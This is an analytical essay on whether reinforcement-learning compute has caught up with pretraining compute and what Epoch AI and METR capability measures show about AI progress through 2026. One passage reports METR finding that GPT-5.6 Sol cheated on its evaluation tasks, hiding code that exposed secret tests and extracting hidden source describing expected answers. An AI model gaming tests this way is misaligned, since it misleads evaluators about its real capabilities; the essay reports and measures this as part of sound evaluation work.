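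Even a longer series might not show the Chinchilla gain. Halving every eight months for 11 years makes about 16 halvings, and the gain is one or two of them. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about five to 14 months, wide enough to hide a change of that size. Gundlach and colleagues note that the scaling recipe behind many models is unknown, so it is also unclear when each developer switched rules. These data measure how well models predict text, so a gain from instruction training or longer reasoning would not appear in them.

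## Has reinforcement learning compute caught up with pretraining?

If the reasoning-model gains were a one-time catch-up, progress should slow once reinforcement learning (RL) uses as much compute as pretraining, so forecasters who take this view need to know when the two match. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep their RL compute confidential, so the public evidence comes mostly from DeepSeek, xAI, Cursor (which makes an AI code editor) and smaller groups that publish their training records.

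### DeepSeek-R1 used less compute than outsiders estimated

The estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP for R1's RL stage, which Josh You used as his starting point, follows from about 2 trillion generated tokens. A model needs roughly two operations per active parameter to generate a token and six more to learn from it, and V3 activates 37 billion parameters for each token:

2 × 10¹² · 37 × 10⁹ · 8 ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOP

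DeepSeek's own figures give a much smaller number. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the trial version, R1-Zero, trained for about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips and R1 itself for about 80 hours on the same number, for a total of about 142,000 chip-hours of RL. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.66 million chip-hours for pretraining V3, so RL took about 5% as much chip time.

Even at the chips' theoretical maximum in 16-bit arithmetic, 142,000 chip-hours would yield only 5 × 10²³ FLOP, less than the estimate. Switching to 8-bit arithmetic would raise the maximum by about half, but real RL runs stay far below a chip's maximum in either format. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes that RL uses 5–20% of the maximum. At that rate, R1's RL stage took between 2.5 × 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, or 1–3% of V3's pretraining.

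The old estimate was therefore probably at least six times too high. By You's arithmetic, correcting an error of that size moves the projected convergence with the largest training runs only a few months later.

The ratio of RL to pretraining compute depends heavily on the base model. The RL stage of Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra took 140,000 hours on H100 chips, almost the same as R1's, but Epoch AI puts that at less than 1% of pretraining compute because the base model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, Epoch AI estimated RL compute from the number of training steps. Ninety steps with 64 problems each, eight attempts per problem and an assumed 10,000 tokens per attempt come to 460 million tokens, or about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

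### The Grok 4 chart

xAI was the first leading developer to suggest that it had reached parity. Its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, included a chart with pretraining compute in white and RL compute in orange, and Ord read it as showing that the two were about equal. xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the written announcement, describes RL "at pretraining scale", with over ten times more compute than before. It gives no figure in FLOP.

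The company's other claims are hard to reconcile. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that xAI used ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3. But R&D World quotes Elon Musk saying that training as a whole grew by an order of magnitude from Grok 2 to Grok 3, and again from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Suppose Grok 3 used 1 unit of compute for pretraining and 0.1 for RL. If Grok 4 kept the same pretraining and raised RL to 1 unit, the total rose from 1.1 units to 2, which is less than double. A tenfold rise in the total would have required about 10 units of RL rather than 1.

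Musk may have meant RL alone in the second step. He may also have counted efficiency gains as compute, since xAI says it made its training six times more efficient. If the chart also includes those gains, Grok 4's RL could have used only about a sixth as many FLOP as its pretraining. The chart is good evidence that xAI put a large share of its training budget into RL, but weaker evidence that RL used as much compute as pretraining.

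xAI's co-founder Jimmy Ba also claimed at the launch that the company had used ten times more compute for RL than any rival. He had an obvious reason to say so, and his competitors don't publish their figures. If he was roughly right, the other leading developers still had about one tenfold increase to go in July 2025, at least on a base as expensive as Grok's.

### Open models and Cursor

Developers of open models were also increasing RL, though they started lower. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports using more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pretraining, and describes other open models as short of post-training compute. Post-training includes more than RL, so the 10% isn't strictly comparable to R1's 5%. But if the figure was close to 10%, DeepSeek roughly doubled its share in 11 months, which is far slower than a tenfold increase every four months.

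The Allen Institute for AI's Olmo models give a similar ratio. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the training cost at $2.75 million, at $2 per H100-hour, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, the RL stage of Olmo 3.1 Think 32B ran for four weeks on 200 chips, or about 134,000 chip-hours, so RL took roughly a tenth of the compute.

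Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that post-training the model took more compute than pretraining its base model had, and that the company scaled RL 20-fold on the same pretrained model it had used for Composer 1. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, went into additional training and RL. If the other 15% was used to pretrain the base model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, then Cursor used nearly six times as much compute as Moonshot had used for pretraining.

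The 85% figure for Composer 2.5 overstates RL's share because it appears to include continued pretraining as well. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor trained the previous version in two phases, first by continuing to pretrain Kimi K2.5 on a data mix that emphasised code and then by RL. Cursor also specialises in one kind of task and starts from a model that another company pretrained, so it can give RL a much larger share than a developer that has to pretrain a general model first.

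The table lists figures for models that allow some comparison. "Disclosed" means the developer published the figure, "estimated" means outsiders calculated it from published details, and "inferred" means it depends on indirect evidence.

| Model | RL compute | Compared with pretraining | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 142,000 chip-hours | 5% of chip-hours | Disclosed |
| DeepSeek-R1, older figure | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 20% of FLOP | Estimated, probably too high |
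| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 140,000 chip-hours, about 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% | Hours disclosed, the rest estimated |
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% | Estimated |
| o3 (April 2025) | 10 times o1's | Unknown | Ratio disclosed; that it means RL compute is inferred |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | About 10 times Grok 3's | About 100% | Disclosed on a chart without units |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | About 10 times o3's | Unknown | Inferred |
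| Olmo 3.1 Think 32B (November 2025) | 134,000 chip-hours | About 10% | Inferred from disclosed hours and cost |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | Unknown | Over 10%, all post-training | Disclosed |
| Composer 1.5 (February 2026) | 20 times Composer 1's | Over 100%, all post-training | Disclosed |
| Composer 2.5 (May 2026) | Unknown | Up to about 570%, with continued pretraining | Inferred from a disclosed share |

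### Chips do less arithmetic in RL

RL takes up a larger share of a developer's chip time than of its FLOP, because it uses chips less efficiently than pretraining. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026) reports that in the main RL stage for two small models, generating text took 81% and 87% of the time of a typical training step.

*Thomson* (2026) reports 35% and 56% utilisation in its two RL stages, compared with 85% in continued pretraining. The researchers measured these rates on a small model and applied them to the large one. At those rates, the large model's RL used about 2 × 10²³ FLOP, counting the chips that ran the grading model. But 85% is far above the 15–35% that Denain and Wu assume for pretraining, so the two reports may not be measuring the same thing. With Denain and Wu's 5–20% for RL, the Thomson figure would fall to 2–8 × 10²² FLOP, about the same as R1's.

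Chip time is a better measure than FLOP for the catch-up argument because it determines cost. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoints of Denain and Wu's ranges are 10% of the chips' maximum speed for RL and 23% for pretraining. At those rates, RL would cost as much as pretraining with only about 43% as many FLOP. Their appendix uses a lower range for RL, 1–10%, and its midpoint would reduce that figure to about 14%. These ranges are too wide to show how long before parity in FLOP the costs would become equal.

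### Compute that the ratio leaves out

Several developers now train one model by RL and use its outputs to teach another. For V3.2, DeepSeek used RL to train a specialist model in each of six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search. The specialists then generated training data for the final model, which went through a further RL stage. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes a similar method with several teachers. Counting only the released model's own RL compute leaves out the RL used to train its teachers, but adding all of the teachers' RL includes compute that also serves later models.

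Even the base model in the best-documented comparison has this problem. DeepSeek taught V3 to reason partly by training it on outputs from its R1 series, yet V3's official compute total includes only 5,000 chip-hours for post-training.

Developers also use compute to make training tasks. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes essentially all of its post-training gains to larger, more varied and more easily checked synthetic data and environments, used with standard training algorithms. Compute spent generating and filtering tasks can improve a model just as RL compute can, but it doesn't clearly count as either pretraining or RL compute.

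Reports on models built on an existing base can mislead in either direction about whether RL compute has caught up with pretraining. CantoneseLLM v2's main RL stage took 1,697 chip-hours, five times as many as its continued pretraining, fine-tuning and preference training together. In *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), RL took 763 chip-hours, less than 2% of the roughly 52,000 used for continued pretraining and fine-tuning. Both sets of figures come from small teams and leave out the base model's original pretraining, so they don't show whether RL compute matches pretraining compute at the frontier.

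Final runs are also a small part of what companies spend on research. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. For two Chinese companies, over periods in 2024 and 2025, they estimate 22.6% at MiniMax (about 12% without its video models) and 12.3% at Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released.

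Much of the compute used for RL is probably in that remainder. The Olmo team ran each post-training stage many times to find good settings, because researchers understand RL less well than pretraining. According to the textbook on post-training, a single test run in research on scaling RL takes 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Failed attempts added 775 chip-hours to CantoneseLLM v2's 1,697. DeepSeek's total for R1 excludes its earlier experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model. Across all its research, a company could easily use more compute for RL than for pretraining, even if RL is the smaller part of each final run.

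This also makes parity a less strict limit than the arithmetic for a single run suggests. At parity, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the compute needed for the final run by 5.5. If OpenAI still used a tenth of its research compute for final runs, it could make that increase without more total compute by raising the share to about 55%. It could do this only once, and it would have to give up about half of its experiments.

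### A larger base model moves the target

Parity also moves whenever a developer pretrains a bigger model. Let N be the number of parameters the model activates for each token, D the number of tokens in pretraining and T the number of tokens it writes during RL. Then

RL compute / pretraining compute ≈ (8 · N · T) / (6 · N · D) = 1.3 · T/D

RL uses as many FLOP as pretraining once the model has generated about three quarters as many tokens in RL as it was pretrained on, regardless of model size. MiMo-V2-Flash was pretrained on 27 trillion tokens, so matching that compute would take about 20 trillion RL tokens, or 2 billion attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

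If a developer makes the model ten times larger and pretrains it on the same text, RL compute still matches pretraining compute after the same number of attempts, but each attempt takes ten times as much compute. Repeating the whole RL programme on the new model would keep the ratio of RL to pretraining compute the same. The ratio falls if the developer releases the new model after fewer attempts or pretrains it on more text.

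Vladimir Nesov thinks OpenAI releases new base models with little RL, then strengthens them with more RL over several versions, so the next base model, again with little RL, looks like a modest step up instead of a sudden jump. This is an outsider's inference, based mainly on changes in prices and in knowledge cutoffs, the dates after which a model has little or no training data.

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Knowledge cutoff | Nesov's reading |
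|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | $10 | September 2024 | GPT-4o's base |
| GPT-5.2 | $14 | August 2025 | Probably a new, larger base |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | $14 | August 2025 | Same base as GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | $15 | August 2025 | Probably the same base as GPT-5.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | $30 | December 2025 | New, larger base with little RL so far |

Prices are a weak guide to model size, since they also reflect profit margins and how much text a model can take in. Nesov thought that GPT-5.4's higher price might be explained by how much text it can take in. He was confident in his reading of GPT-5.5 but called his reading of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 more tenuous. Kourabi and Patel, by contrast, say the whole GPT-5 series up to January 2026 was built on GPT-4o's base model. Another LessWrong user tested what the models knew about events at different dates. The results suggested that GPT-4o through GPT-5.1 share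 a base model and that GPT-5.5 has a new one, but they were unclear for GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4.

If Nesov is right, the cheap phase of RL scaling can begin again with each new base model. Ord puts the pretraining of OpenAI's base at about 10²⁵ FLOP, while Nesov puts the training of 2026's largest models at about 10²⁷. An RL stage as large as the older base's pretraining would be only 1% of the newer figure. At the pace OpenAI set between o1 and o3, RL would take about eight months to grow a hundredfold and close that gap. This would be very expensive in absolute terms, because the growth would start from an RL stage that already matched the older base's pretraining.

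Cursor's next model illustrates the same effect. Cursor and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times more total compute. Suppose Composer 2.5 took 100 units of compute, 15 for the base model and 85 for everything after it. If the new model takes 1,000 units and still uses only 85 after pretraining, the compute used after pretraining goes from nearly six times the base model's compute to less than a tenth of it.

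Nesov expects the target to move more slowly after 2026. He ties the size of practical models to hardware memory, because a model's parameters have to fit in the memory of a group of closely connected chips. Older Nvidia servers offered 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes per group, and newer racks offer 14 to 20. Larger groups allow models with tens of trillions of parameters, but companies need a year or more to build enough of each new system to serve all their users.

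| Year | Largest practical model (parameters) | Growth per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 trillion | |
| 2026 | 20 trillion | 10 times |
| 2028 | 200 trillion | 3.2 times |
| 2032 | 2,000 trillion | 1.8 times |

These figures are Nesov's very approximate estimates, and the growth rates are calculated from them. Separately, he estimates that the compute used to train a leading model will rise from 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026 to 2 × 10²⁹ in 2031, nearly threefold a year. On this view, later base models would arrive less often or grow less each time, which would give RL time to catch up and stay level with pretraining.

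### How close developers were at the end of 2025 and in late 2026

OpenAI's RL compute was probably not far below its pretraining compute at the end of 2025. If o1 used about as much RL compute as R1, and o3 and GPT-5 each used ten times as much as the model before, GPT-5's RL stage took between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. That is 25–100% of the pretraining compute of a 10²⁵ FLOP base model, and possibly more than half of the chip time. Every step in this estimate is uncertain, especially the comparison between o1 and R1. Ord's judgements are a little lower. In October 2025 he wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had probably not quite reached parity but were "probably not far off", and in February 2026 he thought that RL compute could still grow about tenfold before reaching parity.

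xAI had reached parity by its own account. Google and Anthropic had gained more from larger pretraining runs than OpenAI had, so their RL shares were probably lower, though there is almost no direct evidence. Overall, it is likely that the leading developers were spending between a tenth as much on RL as on pretraining and about the same amount. This estimate deserves moderate confidence, because the Grok 4 chart, Ord's judgement and the figures for GPT-5 all point to the same range, but they can't fix a developer's position within it.

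The ratio of RL compute to pretraining compute is much less certain for late 2026. Developers had another year to scale RL, and Cursor had shown that a company can use far more compute on RL than was used to pretrain its base model. But the largest base models had probably also grown about tenfold in size, and a new one may be released with far less RL compute than pretraining compute. A leading developer's RL compute could plausibly have been anywhere from a few percent to more than 100% of its pretraining compute, depending on how recently it had changed its base model. The most likely range is again 10% to 100%, but with low confidence.

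## What the capability record shows: a jump, a steeper slope, or both

Developers publish too little about their RL compute to show when it reached parity, so capability scores are the best place to look for parity's effects. The speed-up is well documented. The catch-up reading also predicts a slowdown, but there is less evidence on that because the measures started to fail at about the time it should have appeared.

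### Epoch AI's test on four measures

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI compared four measures of progress: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index Epoch AI built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2. In WeirdML V2, models write machine-learning code and are scored on how accurately it classifies data.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure, with y as the score and t as the time in years.

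| Curve | Formula | Path it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Global linear | y = a + bt | The same gain every year |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One line for reasoning models, one for the rest, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise linear | A line with at most one break | One change of slope |
| Log-augmented | y = a + t(b + c · ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
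| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration if p is above 1 |
| Exponential | y = a + b · e^(ct) | Gains that grow by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite score at the date t₀ |

A flexible curve can fit past data well and still forecast badly, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. It fitted each curve to the data up to a cutoff date, measured how far the predictions missed later scores, then added one more observation and repeated. The main test was the average error over the six months after each cutoff. Epoch AI chose that period in advance because it was long enough to be a real forecast and short enough for the few years of data available.

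It also prepared the data in four ways, and the main conclusions held under all of them. One used only models that set a new record, and another used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two turned the records into daily series, partly because companies that release models more often can appear to progress faster.

Across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index, the reasoning split forecast best overall. Reasoning models started higher than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. Several of the accelerating curves forecast almost as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not estimate the growth rate precisely.

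None of the eight curves can represent a one-time catch-up, which needs two changes of slope, one upward when RL scaling begins and one downward after parity. The piecewise curve allows only one change. The study is therefore good evidence that progress sped up, but it did not test whether the faster period would end.

WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line fitting it best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggested that the benchmark's conditions are unusually tight, since a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Developers have not focused their RL training on that kind of work. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect.

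All three measures that sped up lean towards programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. If WeirdML V2's trend really is a straight line, models can improve quickly at tasks that resemble their RL environments while improving at the old rate on other coding tasks. One benchmark with a short history can't establish this, but it is a reason to doubt that all capabilities sped up as much as the ECI.

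### How much of the gain was a jump

Epoch AI's ECI trend lines, which use data to 1 September 2026, are based on 13 record-setting reasoning models and 10 others. The line for reasoning models rises 14.2 points a year, and the line for the others rises 6.4. When OpenAI released o1-preview, the reasoning line was 4.7 points higher, a jump equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, the reasoning line had reached 162, while the older line, extended to that date, would have reached 143.7. About 4.7 of the 18 points between them come from the jump and the other 13.5 from the steeper slope. A level shift alone would have put the index at about 148. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166, which rules out a jump followed by a return to the old slope for this period.

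The jump itself is less certain. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 (interval 133 to 138), and the best non-reasoning model that month, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 132.7 (interval 128.5 to 133.8), so the intervals overlap slightly. Whether there was a jump also depends on when the faster trend began.

### A break that came before o1

An earlier analysis by Epoch AI, with data to December 2025, put the break on 8 April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. It covered 149 models released since December 2021, 17 of which had set a record, and fitted two straight lines that had to meet at the break. The best fit rose by 8.3 points a year before April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards.

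The two-line version fit better than a single line on two standard scores that penalise extra parameters (43.6 against 48.8 on the first and 47.0 against 50.4 on the second, where lower is better). When Epoch AI repeatedly resampled the 17 records, the two-line version scored better about 90% of the time on the first and about 80% on the second. The speed-up factor was much less precise, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. The date of the speed-up was also imprecise, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024, but that whole range falls before September 2024.

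The requirement that the lines meet could explain the early date. Suppose o1 really did bring a jump followed by a steeper slope. A fit that allows no jump can reach the higher level only by starting the steep line sooner. Epoch AI's two ECI lines from September 2026 show how much sooner. Running the reasoning line backwards, it meets the other line after

4.7 / (14.2 − 6.4) = 0.6 years

which is early February 2024. A fit without a jump should therefore report a break in early 2024 even if nothing changed until September.

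However, models without reasoning training also sped up in 2024. The table gives the gain between record-setting models, calculated from Epoch AI's scores.

| From | To | ECI gain | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) | GPT-4.5 (February 2025), non-reasoning models only | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 13.4 | 14.8 |
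| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 12.5 | 14.9 |

The old rate of about 6 points a year is the average of a year with almost no progress and a year with a gain of 11 points. The flat year may partly reflect measurement error, because GPT-4's score is uncertain by several points in either direction, and if it was too high, the next year's models would look stagnant. Before and during the spread of reasoning models, the best models that Epoch AI classes as non-reasoning were improving at about three quarters of the later pace.

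Several causes could account for this. One is more training compute, since OpenAI used about ten times as much for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4. Some analysts also suspect that Anthropic had already used RL on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was unusually good at programming when it came out in June 2024. If so, sorting models by whether they write out their reasoning credits some of RL's early gains to the non-reasoning group. Or progress in pretraining, data and other methods may have recovered after a slow 2023.

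Epoch AI found a smaller speed-up of 40% in the time horizon and dated it to October 2024. Another analyst's similar fit to METR's data put the break in February or March 2024. The same measure can thus support a break before or after o1, depending on the models and the version of the data used.

The slope is steeper whether the new trend starts in early 2024 or with o1. There is a jump if the trend starts with o1, but not if it starts in early 2024, because o1 then falls on the trend line. The early date also weakens the link between RL and the faster trend, since RL scaling cannot have caused gains in the spring of 2024 unless developers were using it months before they announced it.

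### METR's doubling times

METR's January 2026 revision more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more. METR reported three doubling times for both the old and new task suites, depending on where the trend starts.

| Models released | Original suite | Revised suite |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
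| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure since 2019 stayed the same partly because METR kept its original estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The later figures fell because the new suite shortened the horizons of older models and lengthened those of newer ones. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. METR thinks the added tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. It had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

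A trend measured from 2024 starts at a low point, because horizons had barely grown in the year after GPT-4. It also covers the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where progress on METR's scale is easiest. METR's original estimates put Claude 3 Opus at about 6 minutes in February 2024 and o1 at 39 minutes that December, so models crossed most of it within a year. Part of the 2024 speed-up could therefore come from the scale.

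The later gains are harder to explain as a one-time catch-up. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, already past the flat stretch, had a time horizon of about an hour in February 2025. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, which is 3.6 doublings in 346 days, or one every 97 days.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its method. Its fitting program had penalized steep success curves, which flattened them and lengthened the estimated time horizons of the strongest models. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours, the figure in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, to just under 12.

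The correction hardly alters the trend. A 20% cut removes about a third of a doubling, and an 89-day trend from the start of 2024 to late 2025 contains nearly eight doublings, so the doubling time lengthens to roughly 92 days. Before the correction, METR had revised its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 to 123 days after adding Claude Opus 4.6, according to akimakimov in *AGI Progress Journal*.

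Individual horizons are much less secure. METR's analysis tried several reasonable alternatives on Claude Opus 4.6, and most of them lowered its 50% horizon.

- Using only the tasks that METR has kept private gives 7 hours 11 minutes, because the model did very well on five public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.
- Allowing for errors in the estimated length of tasks lowers the figure by about 25–40%, though the true effect could be close to zero.
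- Other shapes for the success curve lower it by up to 35%.

If 7 hours is right, the doubling time from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 is about 122 days instead of 97, which is still much shorter than seven months.

An independent check supports the same conclusion. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on each task, including tasks that some people failed. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, although counting the failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. One possible bias remains untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could change.

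### The claim that the 80% horizon slowed after o3

The 80% time horizon's apparent return to its old slope after o3 is weaker evidence of a slowdown than it looks, because METR does not measure the 80% horizon separately. It calculates both horizons from the same curve:

h₈₀ = h₅₀ · (1/4)^(1/β)

The gap between a model's 50% and 80% horizons depends only on β, the steepness of its success curve. If two models have the same 50% horizon, the one with the lower β has a shorter 80% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was roughly 12 hours and the 80% horizon roughly 70 minutes, about a tenfold gap, compared with four to six times in METR's original study.

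Failures on very easy tasks account for much of the wider gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. METR's curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a task of a few minutes, so each such failure flattens the fitted curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. When METR repeated the fit as if Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours, which brings the gap back within its earlier range.

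METR also compared its alternatives by how well they predicted results on task families it had left out of the fit. The version that gives every model the same β predicted best. This keeps the ratio between the two horizons constant, so growth in one cannot slow unless growth in the other does too.

The apparent bend after o3 should carry little weight. The March correction changed earlier models' 80% horizons more than recent ones, which altered the slope of the trend. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. A participant in the discussion of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also thought that estimates at 80% depended mostly on the analyst's prior assumptions.

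### Testing the predicted slowdown against 2026

Josh You calculates that RL compute would converge with the largest training runs between September 2025 and April 2026. A rough, testable version of his argument is that ECI would then rise by about 8 points a year. This assumes that RL scaling caused all of the difference between 6.4 and 14.2 points a year, and that its contribution dropped to a fifth.

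A slowdown of that size did not happen in the autumn of 2025. At 8 points a year, the index would have risen from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 157 by June 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, and even the lower end of its interval, 159.3, is above that. The index rose as fast in the ten months after GPT-5 as in the eleven months before it.

A slowdown that began in the spring of 2026 would be much harder to detect. Epoch AI's published forecast range for the next record extends to about 3.5 points below the trend. If the index rose 8 points a year instead of 14.2, it would fall behind the trend by about 6 points a year and take seven months to drop below that range. A slowdown that began in mid-April would therefore become visible in mid-November.

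In the data to 1 September, the last record dates from 9 June. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, both released in July, scored just below it, at 161.1 and 161.6. Nearly three months without a record is not unusual, since more than three months passed between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the middle of the fast period. If the trend holds, the record should be about 170 at the end of 2026, with a likely range of 166 to 176.

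METR's time horizon is a poorer test, even over a period when it worked. In METR's original figures, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 91 minutes in April 2025, and its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 162 minutes on 19 November. The doubling time between those two models was about 263 days, longer than the old seven months, which would have suggested a slowdown. Five days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 289 minutes, and the doubling time since o3 fell to about 134 days. The LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat* argues that METR's data show a trend over several years but are too noisy for shorter periods. It points out that the uncertainty intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the newer model was plainly better.

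In 2026 the tasks also became too easy to measure the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated. None of the suite's tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, so METR treats any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable. An August copy of METR's results page listed no update after 8 May, when Claude Mythos Preview was added, and no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. The page reports no evidence of slowing, but the measurements stop just when a slowdown after parity would have begun to show.

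METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol shows how little we can now conclude from the old suite. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model hid code in its interim submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

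| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February, a four-month doubling time would give about 27 hours by the end of June, and a seven-month doubling time about 19. The standard figure is below both projections, but its interval includes them. The other figures are far above both. METR considered none of the numbers robust. Based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared, it concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI's legal and communications staff reviewed the post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

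### Readings since October 2026

METR released a new version of its time-horizon chart in November. Its report, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), is titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks far longer than those in the old suite and some that are more open-ended. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement. AIs designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

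That is evidence against a general slowdown by autumn 2026, at least on tasks with a checkable answer. It also fits the WeirdML V2 results, where gains depend on how closely a task resembles what developers train for.

Evidence from everyday work gives less support to a fast trend. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared forecasts based on METR's chart with OpenAI's published data on its internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, the length of task that OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. Naam takes this as a sign that benchmarks select for clear-cut tasks. Four months at one company is a short record, and OpenAI's staff may also have given their models harder work as the models improved. But slower growth is what we would expect if RL gains carry over poorly to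 messy tasks.

Anthropic's data suggest the opposite. METR spent 11 weeks inside the company and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's version of the ECI had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in research.

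Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's overall estimate that progress is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR also estimates that AI use accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but calls this figure highly uncertain. The article notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful, and that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the speedup look larger.

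Epoch AI's public scores give a partial check. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 ECI points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025. From then until Claude Fable 5, they gained about 22 points a year, 1.7 times as fast. No Anthropic model had scored higher than Claude Fable 5 by 1 September 2026, and extending the second period to that date lowers the rate to about 17 points a year and the ratio to 1.3. The public scores therefore support an acceleration at Anthropic, but the size of the acceleration depends on the end date.

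The best score from any company rose at about 15 points a year both before and after GPT-5. In September 2025 Anthropic's best model was about three points behind GPT-5, and by June 2026 Anthropic held the record. At least part of Anthropic's acceleration was therefore catching up with rivals, which raises its own trend but not the industry's.

### Why the record cannot tell a long catch-up from a new slope

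After a long catch-up ends, the index still takes several months to fall clearly below the path of a lasting faster trend. Anything else that speeds up progress during those months can hide the difference, and two such influences arrived in 2026.

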